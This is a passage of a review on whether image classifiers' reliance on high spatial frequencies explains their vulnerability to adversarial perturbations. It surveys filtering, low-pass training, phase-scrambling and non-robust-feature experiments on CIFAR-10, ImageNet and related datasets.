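Adversarial training changes much more than a network's use of frequencies. In the 2020 study by Chen and colleagues, when shape and texture conflicted, standard networks chose the shape about 25% of the time and adversarially trained ones about 67% of the time. Individual neurons in the adversarially trained networks also detected simpler patterns and responded to fewer kinds of image. Any of these changes could contribute to robustness, and a preference for low frequencies could be a by-product of them, for instance because outlines and overall shapes survive blurring better than fine textures.

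The causal direction is also uncertain. During adversarial training, a network is trained on perturbations with a lot of high-frequency power and learns to tolerate them. An attacker then has to use perturbations that still work, so the spectrum of successful perturbations shifts towards lower frequencies. This shift would happen whether reliance on high frequencies caused the original vulnerability or the perturbations contained high frequencies for some other reason.

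The spectrum of a perturbation also doesn't directly measure reliance. It shows where a network is sensitive to an attack, and sensitivity to a frequency is not the same as reliance on it, as with Fourier heat maps. The spectrum therefore can't independently explain why the attack works. Reliance on particular frequencies doesn't always go with vulnerability either, since ImageNet classes with frequency shortcuts kept higher accuracy under FGSM than other classes did.

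Two classifiers can also differ in robustness even when the perturbations against them have similar frequency profiles. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) built a CIFAR-10 classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise from them. PGD perturbations against this classifier had little high-frequency power, much like those against an adversarially trained network. The classifier resisted small perturbations better than a standard network, but it still needed adversarial training to reach competitive robust accuracy.

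Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) show in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* that even a very strong correlation can be misleading. They studied seven networks whose training encouraged them to match brain scans of people looking at pictures, each using a different region of the visual system, along with four control networks. They measured the share of the PGD perturbations' power in each octave and compared it with the networks' robustness, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

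| Frequencies, in cycles per image | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The high-frequency claim predicts the negative correlation in the top octave. The positive correlation in the octave from 28 to 56 cycles, the band that people rely on most in the noise-masking study, is even stronger. Despite this correlation, networks became less robust when Shao and colleagues trained them to rely more on that band, and shifting networks towards the lowest frequencies helped only modestly.

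## Does reducing high-frequency reliance make classifiers resist attack?

Making a classifier rely on low frequencies usually leaves it easy to attack. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a network that classified images equally well with or without their high frequencies misclassified more than 99.9% of them under a PGD attack. Some ways of reducing reliance on high frequencies make networks harder to fool, but the gain is often small and depends on the images.

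The correlation between robustness and low-frequency reliance can't establish causation, but an intervention can help. Researchers change how much a network relies on high frequencies, without training it on attacks, and then attack it. If high-frequency reliance is the main cause of vulnerability, removing it should remove most of the vulnerability.

A test of whether reducing high-frequency reliance makes a network resist attack is fair only if that reliance changes, and ideally the researchers check this without using an attack. The attacker must also know about the change. Otherwise, a perturbation computed against the original network may fail against the changed one simply because it was made for a different network.

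### Filters and JPEG compression

The most direct intervention is to remove high frequencies from every image before the network receives it. JPEG compression roughly does this. It cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of cosine waves and rounds their strengths, usually in larger steps for the finer waves, so many faint, fine waves are rounded to zero. Several groups proposed it as a defence for this reason, but in 2019 Yin and colleagues described the defences based on this idea as unsuccessful.

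Their explanation is that a standard network is vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who knows about the filter can search the frequencies it lets through. Suppose a filter keeps only the central 16 by 16 block of a CIFAR-10 image's spectrum, a quarter of the coefficients. Random noise would lose three quarters of its power, which halves its amplitude. A perturbation that uses only frequencies inside the block would lose no power, and the attacker could still adjust 256 coefficients per colour channel.

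Yin's group based this argument on Fourier heat maps, not on an attack restricted to low frequencies. The single waves they added to ImageNet photographs changed a typical pixel by about 18/255, more than twice the usual attack limit of 8/255. A network that fails on waves this strong might still withstand a faint adversarial perturbation at the same frequencies, so the argument needed a direct test.

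Filters can look effective if the attacker doesn't know about them. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, computed perturbations against an ordinary network and tried them on networks trained with a low-pass filter in front. The stricter the filter, the less often the perturbations worked. This was true for CIFAR-10, SVHN's house numbers and Small ImageNet, the group's own set of 224-pixel photographs in ten broad classes.

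JPEG can also mislead researchers who do include it in the attack. Because of the rounding, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the compressed image, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to find a perturbation. The attack then fails even if harmful perturbations exist. Attackers can avoid this by leaving out the rounding when they compute the gradient.

Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that blurring images offers some protection against attack. They put a fixed Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels in front of a ResNet-18 and trained the network on CIFAR-10 through it. On these 32-pixel-wide images, the blur halves the amplitude of a wave with 4 cycles across the image and leaves about 6% of the amplitude of a wave with 8. The network still classified about 90% of clean images correctly. The attacks could follow the gradient through the blur. The group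 measured the smallest perturbation that fooled each network, whereas most other studies measure accuracy under a fixed limit on perturbation size.

### Training on low frequencies alone

A stronger test is to train a network only on images without high frequencies. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 networks on low-pass filtered images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same image size but 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (64-pixel images). The filter kept a central block with a quarter of the coefficients. They compared these networks with ordinary and adversarially trained ones using a 20-step PGD attack, and the table gives their accuracy.

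| Dataset | Training | Whole images | Low-pass images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.4% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-pass images | 92.0% | 91.5% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 82.0% | 78.6% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Low-pass images | 67.9% | 68.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 54.2% | 50.3% | 27.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 60.5% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
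| Tiny ImageNet | Low-pass images | 55.8% | 56.8% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 46.6% | 32.2% | 23.3% |

The networks trained on low-pass images were about equally accurate on images with and without high frequencies, so the training had removed nearly all their reliance on that band. This check doesn't depend on an attack. PGD attacks still fooled these networks almost every time.

The Tiny ImageNet results are especially hard to reconcile with the strong version of the high-frequency claim. The adversarially trained network lost almost a third of its accuracy when the filter removed high frequencies, while the network trained on low-pass images lost none. The adversarially trained network therefore relied more on high frequencies, yet it was the only one of the two with any resistance to the attack.

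The attacks also shifted to the frequencies that the networks used. Perturbations against the networks trained on low-pass images had a larger share of their power at low frequencies than those against ordinary networks, and the low-frequency part caused most of the damage. This happened even though an attacker could have used high frequencies, since the networks received unfiltered images at test time and had never learned to ignore high frequencies.

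Even ordinary networks were not always most vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations. When the group filtered perturbations before adding them to clean images, the high-frequency part did more damage than the low-frequency part on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The evidence that attacks on convolutional networks work mainly through middle and high frequencies came from CIFAR-10 and may not apply to other images.

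The filter may not have gone low enough. When the researchers kept only the central 8 by 8 block of CIFAR-10's spectrum, the adversarially trained network was 57.8% accurate, the one trained on low-pass images 45.3% and the ordinary one 17.9%. The adversarially trained network therefore made better use of the lowest frequencies, and the low-pass network's weakness may have been in frequencies of about 4 to 8 cycles. But people can easily see these frequencies in a CIFAR-10 picture, so if they are the weak point, attacks don't depend on detail that people miss.

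### Penalising differences between an image and its filtered copies

Bernhard's group tested stricter limits with a penalty instead of a filter. The network trained on whole images but had to give similar scores to filtered copies:

$$L=L_E(x,y)+\lambda_1\big\|f(x)-f(x_i^{\text{low}})\big\|^2+\lambda_2\big\|f(x)-f(x_j^{\text{high}})\big\|^2$$

Here *L*<sub>E</sub> is the usual loss and *f*(*x*) is the network's list of class scores. The low-pass copy keeps a central block of 2*i* by 2*i* coefficients, and the high-pass copy keeps everything outside a block of 2*j* by 2*j*. Setting λ<sub>2</sub> to zero gives a penalty that favours low frequencies only. The group attacked the networks with PGD at a budget of 0.03, roughly 8/255. The table gives the best accuracy under attack for any choice of blocks.

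| Dataset | Low-frequency penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet | 0% | 36% |

On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency penalty gave no robustness at any setting from *i* = 2 to *i* = 10. At *i* = 2, the penalty pushed the network to give each image scores similar to those for a copy with only 16 coefficients per channel, and clean accuracy fell to 74%. Because even this setting gave no robustness, it is less likely that the network in the 2023 study failed only because its filter was too mild.

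The penalty did work on SVHN, where the best setting was *i* = 6 and the mildest, *i* = 10, gave no robustness. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to the images. House numbers carry most of their useful information at low frequencies, and an ordinary SVHN network was already insensitive to added high-frequency waves. The penalty therefore helped only where ordinary networks relied little on high frequencies. This is the opposite of what we would expect if high-frequency reliance were the main weakness.

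The group tested whether leftover high-frequency information explained the failure on CIFAR-10 by training networks with the same penalty on low-pass images, which left only low frequencies to learn from. Accuracy under attack rose to at most 11%.

The results with both penalties are also evidence against high-frequency reliance as the explanation. On Small ImageNet, networks trained with either penalty alone had no robustness, but the best network trained with both reached 36%. That network had to find label information in each band separately, and a network that needs two sources of evidence to agree may be harder to fool than one that uses either alone. Alternatively, the penalties on the scores may distort the gradient that PGD follows, making the networks look more robust than they are. The researchers followed standard guidelines for detecting this, but a different kind of attack would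 be a useful check.

Adding these penalties to adversarial training raised robustness further, and low frequencies again had no special advantage. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave 84% accuracy on clean images and 55% under attack. A low-frequency penalty with *i* = 4 raised accuracy under attack to 60% but lowered clean accuracy to 79%. A high-frequency penalty with *j* = 6 also raised accuracy under attack to 60%, with no loss on clean images. The group suggests that adversarial training already pushes a network towards low frequencies, so it can help to add a penalty that keeps the network using some of the others.

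### Giving networks the frequency preferences of robust ones

In May 2026, Shao and colleagues published the most detailed intervention study so far. It began with the brain-matched networks described earlier. Their robustness rose almost in step with the share of perturbation power at 28 to 56 cycles per image. It also rose with the share below 3.5 cycles and fell with the share at 56 to 112 cycles. Networks matched to later stages of the brain's object-recognition pathway were more robust than those matched to earlier stages. Networks matched to random signals, or to scans of people looking at different pictures, lacked this advantage.

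The correlations come from only ten networks, each compared with the same ordinary network. They suggest that the robust networks might be robust because they rely on the middle band, which people rely on most, or because they rely on the lowest frequencies. The group tested both explanations by training new networks to prefer one band or the other, without using any brain data.

They did this by scrambling phases, on which edges and shapes depend. For each altered training image, the group kept the strength of every wave but replaced its phase φ with

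$$\phi'=\angle\big(M\,e^{i\phi}+(1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\big)$$

where φ<sub>r</sub> is a random phase, ∠ takes the angle of a complex number, and *M* is a mask between 0 and 1. Where *M* is 1 the phase stays as it was, and where *M* is 0 it becomes random. The picture then has normal shapes in the chosen band and meaningless patterns of normal strength everywhere else.

Scrambling fine detail should change what a network relies on more than filtering it out does. A network trained on some filtered images can still use fine detail whenever it is present, but using scrambled detail leads to mistakes. Repeating the experiment with ordinary filters shifted the networks' reliance less precisely and made none of them more robust.

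The group trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories. In most conditions, they scrambled 30% of the training images to induce a weak preference and 50% to induce a strong one. For each version, they trained five networks with different random starting weights and attacked them with PGD at seven budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. They summarised robustness as the area under the accuracy-versus-budget curve.

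| Intended change | What the scrambling did | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the middle band | Kept phases in an octave centred on about 40 cycles | Lower, and lower still in the strong version |
| Towards the lowest frequencies | Kept phases below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Towards low frequencies, one mask | Kept phases according to a Gaussian mask that falls to a half at 28 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
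| Towards low frequencies, mixed masks | Used Gaussian masks of different widths | Similar or slightly higher |
| Towards both the middle and the lowest | Applied the first or the second mask to each altered image | Lower |
| Away from the middle band | Scrambled only that band | Lower |
| Away from the lowest frequencies | Scrambled only those below 3.5 cycles | Lower, with a larger drop |

The mixed masks used the blur levels from Jang and Tong's training, and the strong version altered 80% of the images.

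The near-perfect correlation for the middle band was therefore a poor guide to what makes a network robust. Networks that shifted towards this band were more robust if brain data caused the shift, but less robust if scrambling did. When the networks preferred both the middle and lowest bands, their frequency profile was closer to that of the brain-matched networks, but they were still less robust than ordinary ones.

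The low-frequency preference helped a little. To test whether it could explain the benefit of brain data, the group retrained two kinds of low-frequency network from pretrained weights, using the same recipe as for the brain-matched networks. The network that preferred frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted towards low frequencies about twice as far as the brain-matched networks, yet it was no more robust than any of them. The one trained with mixed masks shifted up to four times as far, but was only as robust as a brain-matched network that had hardly shifted. This suggests that a low-frequency preference is not the main reason for the brain-matched networks' robustness. If it were, a much larger shift should have made a network at least as robust as they were.

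Shao and colleagues conclude that frequency preferences mostly accompany more brain-like representations and are not the main source of robustness. They think the main source may be how a network arranges images internally. They allow that low frequencies make a limited contribution, but even this is uncertain. In their results section, they describe the low-frequency networks as about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so, but in their methods section they describe all the networks with imposed frequency preferences as similarly robust or less so.

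### How well the scrambling experiment tests the claim

This experiment's main weakness is that it uses the spectra of adversarial perturbations to measure reliance, which builds in part of the link it was meant to test. The finding that shifts were two to four times as large depends on the same measure. Testing accuracy on filtered images, as Huang's group did in 2023, would have given independent evidence.

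Different measures of frequency reliance can give considerably different results. Perturbation spectra suggest that adversarial training makes a network rely more on low frequencies. But when Subramanian and colleagues added noise to one frequency band at a time, they found that adversarial training widened the range of frequencies in which noise disrupts a network. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a range of about 6 octaves, the widest of their 76 networks. Among ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of adversarial training, the more robust networks had wider ranges. The researchers nevertheless proposed that narrowing a network's range to match the human one might make it more robust. The scrambling experiment tests this proposal only indirectly, because it didn't narrow the range as measured by noise.

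Robustness fell both when the researchers pushed networks towards the middle band and when they pushed them away from it. Some of the loss may therefore come from training on scrambled, partly meaningless images instead of natural ones, whichever band stays intact. A network that is less accurate in general will also be less accurate under attack, and the group's summary score doesn't separate this general loss of accuracy from a specific loss of robustness. Comparing networks with the same accuracy on clean images would help separate them.

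Scrambling the phases also leaves the strength of every wave intact. Ricci's group found that early in training, networks can distinguish some classes, such as cotton and lace, by strengths alone. A network could therefore still use the strength of high frequencies to predict the label after their phases had become useless.

No condition scrambled only the top octave, from 56 to 112 cycles, which would be the most direct test of the high-frequency claim. The closest was the single Gaussian mask, which left phases partly intact at 28 cycles and mostly scrambled them by 56. The researchers took its width, 1.5 pixels, from Li's blur experiments, but that width corresponds to a cutoff near 4 cycles on a 32-pixel image and near 28 on a 224-pixel image. Different shapes therefore remained, so the two groups imposed quite different preferences. This may partly explain why Li's group reported a clearer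 benefit.

Shao's group also notes that it changed the training images but not the network. In the brain, a preference for certain frequencies may come partly from fixed wiring, and a network with such a preference built in might behave differently. Li's blur layer is one such design, though it also changes the gradients used in training and attack.

### Which version of the claim survives?

Together, the interventions refute the claim that reliance on high frequencies is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, at least for the networks and datasets tested. The scrambling experiment is evidence against it, but the low-pass networks of 2023 are better evidence because the researchers confirmed, without using an attack, that these networks had lost their reliance on high frequencies. If that reliance were the main cause, the networks should have resisted most attacks, but they resisted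 almost none. The images in that study were at most 64 pixels wide, but Bernhard's low-frequency penalty also failed on 224-pixel photographs.

Large networks may also be vulnerable while having little high-frequency reliance to reduce. Huang and colleagues' 2026 study of diffusion models included a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet. PGD perturbations against it had less high-frequency power than those against a standard CIFAR-10 network, and more middle-frequency power than those against the other two ImageNet models compared.

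The evidence does not rule out the weak version of the claim, that high-frequency reliance is one of several weaknesses. Accuracy at 8/255 is a poor test of it because a real improvement may not show up at that budget. Li's ResNet-18 trained with mouse data took perturbations more than twice as large to fool as the ordinary ResNet-18 did, but both would score close to zero at 8/255. The low-pass networks of 2023 could have improved by a similar amount without the table showing it. To test the weak version, researchers would need to measure the smallest successful perturbation before and after removing high-frequency reliance, using attacks that adapt to the change.

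Some networks do resist attack better at small budgets. Lu and colleagues trained networks on images that imitate the development of human sight, then attacked them with a budget of 0.001. Accuracy was 39% under PGD and 40% under FGSM, compared with 11% and 17% for an ordinary network. This budget is only about a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the attacked image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round the perturbation away, and the gain is little evidence of robustness at 8/255.

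Whether a pattern is faint seems to matter more for this gain than whether it is fine. When the researchers trained networks with only one of the restrictions, removing weak waves improved robustness most, while blur mainly helped with blurred and compressed images. High frequencies may matter mostly because fine patterns tend to be faint.

Changing how a network handles high frequencies internally can also help. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* reports that AlexNet was more robust with low-pass filters before the steps that shrink its internal images. Without such filters, shrinking can turn fine patterns into coarse ones. For example, keeping every second pixel of a 32-pixel row makes a wave of 15 cycles indistinguishable from a wave of one cycle. An attacker can then use a fine pattern to imitate a coarse one inside the network.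 The filters would weaken that kind of attack even if the network had never used fine detail to recognise anything.

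## What else could link high-frequency reliance to adversarial vulnerability?

High-frequency reliance and adversarial vulnerability could have a common cause. The best-known proposal is that networks learn any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that a tiny change can reverse. Many of these patterns may be fine and faint, but they don't have to be. Other researchers investigate whether the cause is which frequencies carry label information, or how a network arranges classes internally.

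### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations work by altering patterns that really do predict the label. In their theory, a feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if

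$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

so that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network has no reason to avoid fragile features.

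Neither condition involves frequency, so a low-frequency feature can be non-robust and a high-frequency one robust. Suppose ships were on average 3 brightness steps lighter than mid-grey and trucks 3 steps darker, with little variation. Average brightness, the lowest-frequency feature of an image, would then identify the class, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps could make a ship darker than a typical truck. A zebra's stripes have a much higher frequency, but if the light and dark stripes differ by 100 steps, the same attacker can't erase them.

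Still, the theory suggests why fragile features in photographs might often be fine ones. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simplified task in which the images of each class form a Gaussian cloud and the attacker pays a price *C* for the size of the perturbation. If the waves in the images are uncorrelated and wave *f* has variance τ<sub>f</sub>, their formula for the extra loss that the attacker causes becomes a sum over waves:

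$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}-\mathcal{L}=\sum_f\left[\left(\frac{C\tau_f}{C\tau_f-1}\right)^2-1\right]$$

Suppose the faintest wave has 12 cycles per image and *C* is 2/τ<sub>12</sub>. That wave adds 3 to the loss. Under the inverse-square law, a one-cycle wave has 144 times the variance and adds only about 0.007. Fine detail is most vulnerable in this model because it is faint. For a given total variance, the extra loss would be smallest if all waves were equally strong. The loss measures how well a Gaussian fits the images, not how many a classifier gets wrong, so it is only a rough guide to real networks.

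### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested the theory by training a network on images whose labels looked wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and compute a small perturbation that makes the network choose it.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture of a dog that the network now classifies as a cat gets the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
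4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

On CIFAR-10, the perturbations changed a typical pixel value by about 2 steps out of 255. The target classes were random in one version of the experiment and followed a fixed rule in the other, such as labeling every dog "frog". The table gives the accuracy of the new networks. Restricted ImageNet groups a subset of ImageNet into a few broad classes.

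| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned to answer "frog" whenever it detected a dog's shape would get every ordinary dog wrong. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far above chance, so it must come mostly from the perturbations. If the perturbations had only exploited accidental flaws in the first network, a second network trained on them would not have learned anything about real frogs.

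Researchers have since repeated the experiment. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) got 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used random target labels on five medical datasets, with a budget of 4/255. The new networks did well above chance on all five. On images of tissue, for instance, they got 59.2%, where guessing would give 11%.

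Adversarial training, which discourages a network from using these features, lowered accuracy on the medical tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1%. But when the researchers corrupted the test images with noise, blur and similar damage, the adversarially trained network scored 45.8%, compared with 24.9% for the ordinary one.

### Leaks and bugs

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several comments on the theory published in the online journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation may also carry traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Randomly relabelling the images removes the feature's link with the label, but the attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards each image's new label, and a network can learn from that weak link.

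Goh measured this leakage with ten provably robust linear features. A linear classifier trained on them scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 when the target labels were random. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the result for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%. Leakage may therefore explain a larger share of the random-label result than Goh's comment suggests. When the target labels followed the fixed rule, the same features gave 6.8%, which is below chance, so that version of the experiment is much better evidence for the theory.

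*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some perturbations don't use shared features. The method looks for a perturbation that fools one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still give the right answer. At a budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A new network also learned nothing useful from them. Training on them under the fixed rule gave 2.5% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 23.7% for PGD.

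Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with slight random noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on average brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of its training labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its prediction for almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, but lost that robustness while memorising the wrong labels. Useful high-frequency detail can't be the cause here, because the only information about the true class is the average brightness, which is at zero frequency.

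Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), that such bugs exist. They argued that fixing the flaws of individual networks won't be enough while networks still learn fragile features. They said they had never claimed that every adversarial perturbation exploits a useful feature, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They also welcomed the finding that networks can classify ImageNet from high frequencies alone, as another example of networks learning from data that look meaningless to people. High-frequency detail is therefore a plausible source of non-robust features, though a pattern that is hard for people to see isn't necessarily easy for an attacker to reverse.

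*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions whether non-robust features are broadly useful. This group, which is not the one that used mouse data, built versions of CIFAR-10 containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on each version in four ways, three of them without labels. In the worst of the four cases, networks kept 79% of the accuracy they reached with ordinary images when trained on the robust features, but only 31% when trained on the non-robust ones. The group calls non-robust features shortcuts that suit a particular kind of training. A classifier trained with labels can still rely on such shortcuts, which weakens the objection. Two of the label-free methods also train networks to restore missing or noisy parts of an image, and faint patterns help little with that task.

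### How many attacks use features?

Crawford's group tried to measure how often attacks exploit bugs rather than features. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starting weights. A perturbation that hardly changes the copies' average answer probably exploits a bug, while one that changes it as much as swapping in a real image of the target class probably alters features that all the networks use.

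The balance depended on the perturbation budget. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64% of successful PGD perturbations at 1/255 changed the copies' answer by less than a tenth as much as they changed the attacked network's. The share fell to 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. By this measure, nearly all successful attacks at 8/255, the usual budget, alter shared features. But the measure could overcount features because it depends on transfer between networks of the same design. If small kernels made every ResNet-50 oversensitive to the same fine patterns, perturbations would transfer even if those patterns did not help predict the class.

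The researchers then tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. This reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28%, but the smallest perturbation that altered shared features stayed at about 3/255, compared with 13/255 after adversarial training. So a network can lose many of its bugs and still keep its fragile features, much as Engstrom and colleagues had argued.

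Removing fragile features from the data is harder. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses, and found that ordinary training on them gave some robustness. In Crawford's version of this test, accuracy at 3/255 rose from 3.7% to 42.2%, but at 8/255 it was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most successful attacks at 8/255 again altered shared features, so the network had apparently learned new fragile features from the supposedly robust images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes a possible reason, which is that fragile features may respond to small patterns that normally occur inside larger, robust ones. For example, a few pixels of an ear's edge may be enough to suggest an ear.

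### Moving the label to other frequencies

If networks are fragile wherever they find useful information, changing where that information lies should move the fragility. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested this by measuring an image's distance from the decision boundary, the set of points where a network's answer changes. For a chosen set *S* of waves, this distance, or margin, is

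$$m_S(x)=\min_{\delta\in S}\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x)$$

where *F*(*x*) is the network's answer. A small margin means that an attack using only those waves can succeed with a small perturbation.

They measured margins for equally large blocks of waves, from the lowest frequencies to the highest. On ImageNet and on MNIST's handwritten digits, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were similar across the spectrum. Unlike the ImageNet result, Nie's result for CLIP showed that high-frequency attacks were more efficient. The two studies used different networks and kinds of budget, and Nie's high band had the advantage of containing more waves, which equal blocks remove.

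The researchers then reversed the order of the frequencies in every image, so that coarse shading became fine detail and vice versa, and trained networks of the same design on the reversed images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins largely reversed too, becoming small at high frequencies. The networks' design can't explain this change, because only the images differed.

In another experiment, they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping a quarter of the coefficients. A DenseNet-121 trained on these images developed large margins at high frequencies and lost only about 3 points of accuracy on ordinary images. Continuing to train an ordinary network on the filtered images for a few epochs had the same effect on its margins.

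This helps to explain why attacks on Huang's low-pass networks moved to low frequencies. Training doesn't reward a network for responding to frequencies that its training images lack, so attacks work better at other frequencies. This doesn't always hold, since Godfrey's networks stayed sensitive to low frequencies that were missing from their training images.

The experiments are good evidence that the training data determine where a network is fragile. They are weaker evidence that label information determines this, because reversing the spectrum also moves the strongest waves, and filtering out a band removes its strength along with its information. The group's simplest artificial dataset has the same problem, since its one informative direction had a variance of 25 and the other 99 had a variance of 1. The network could have found the informative direction by its larger variance.

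Another artificial dataset separates the two better. A network could tell its classes apart along either of two directions. Along the weak direction, the classes lay at −ε and +ε. Along the other, much stronger direction, they alternated at intervals of 10. With ε above 0.5, the network used only the weak direction, presumably because a single straight boundary is easier to learn than an alternating pattern. A perturbation of length 0.5 could then reverse its answer, whereas a boundary halfway between the alternating groups would have required a perturbation of length 5. So a network can rely on a weak, easily perturbed feature even when a more robust one is available, because the weak one is simpler to use.

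Adversarial training increased margins most at high frequencies, even though the perturbations used to train the CIFAR-10 network had hardly any high-frequency content. This is evidence against the earlier suggestion that such networks simply learn to tolerate the fine-grained noise in their training images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest instead that moving the training images slightly in some directions can make a network stop using information in quite different directions.

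### Whether attacks follow the useful frequencies

If the training data determine which frequencies a network is vulnerable to, networks trained on different datasets should be vulnerable in different frequency bands. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with attacks confined to one frequency at a time. Ordinary networks were most vulnerable at high frequencies when trained on CIFAR-10, but at low and middle frequencies when trained on Tiny ImageNet or ImageNet.

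To see which frequencies were useful, the researchers trained other networks while deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter made little difference except on CIFAR-10. Low-frequency attacks therefore worked best on the datasets where networks most needed low frequencies.

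We would expect this pattern if attacks follow the frequencies a network uses, but three datasets are a small sample. The attacks also took the sign of the gradient, which adds high frequencies, although the researchers saw similar results with attacks that avoid this step. Huang and colleagues changed the spectrum of an attack by training differently on the same dataset, so the dataset is not the only influence on the spectrum.

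### How a network arranges its classes

High-frequency reliance and adversarial vulnerability could both result from the geometry of a network's internal activity. When an object turns or the light changes, its image changes, and so does the pattern of activity in the network. All the patterns that one object can produce form its manifold. Shao and colleagues suggest that a network is robust when the manifolds of different objects are easy to separate. Such a network would favour features that differ between objects but stay stable as one object moves, such as coarse shape, over fine texture. It would therefore prefer low frequencies as a by-product of having separable manifolds.

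A simple inequality shows what this requires. Let *m* be the distance from an image's internal representation to the boundary between classes, and let *K* be the most that the network can stretch any change to the image. Then a perturbation δ can change the answer only if

$$\|\delta\|_2\ge\frac{m}{K}$$

Robustness depends on how far apart the classes are (*m*) relative to how much the network magnifies small changes (*K*). Moving classes apart increases *m*, but doubling every distance inside the network would also double *K*, leaving robustness unchanged. Frequency matters in this account because a network may magnify changes at some frequencies more than at others.

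Some of the evidence comes from previous work, cited by Shao and colleagues, in which the brain-matched networks described earlier formed more compact and more separable groups for each category. In the same work, giving networks only the coarse geometry of the brain's responses reproduced the gain in robustness, at least qualitatively. This second result is the strongest support for the account because the experiment changed the geometry directly.

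Shao's group also compared how networks and human brains arrange the same pictures. They measured the distance between responses to each pair of pictures, then checked whether pairs far apart in a network were also far apart in brain scans. Training networks to prefer certain frequencies evidently did little to change this arrangement, and most of these networks matched the brain about as well as an ordinary network did. One kind, trained with strong scrambling and mixed low-frequency masks, matched two earlier visual areas slightly better, but still much less well than the brain-matched networks did.

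This comparison favours the brain-matched networks because they were trained to resemble the brain. A network can also resemble the brain without having well-separated classes. Finally, the account needs a measure of geometry that is independent of attacks; otherwise, it may only redescribe robustness instead of explaining it.

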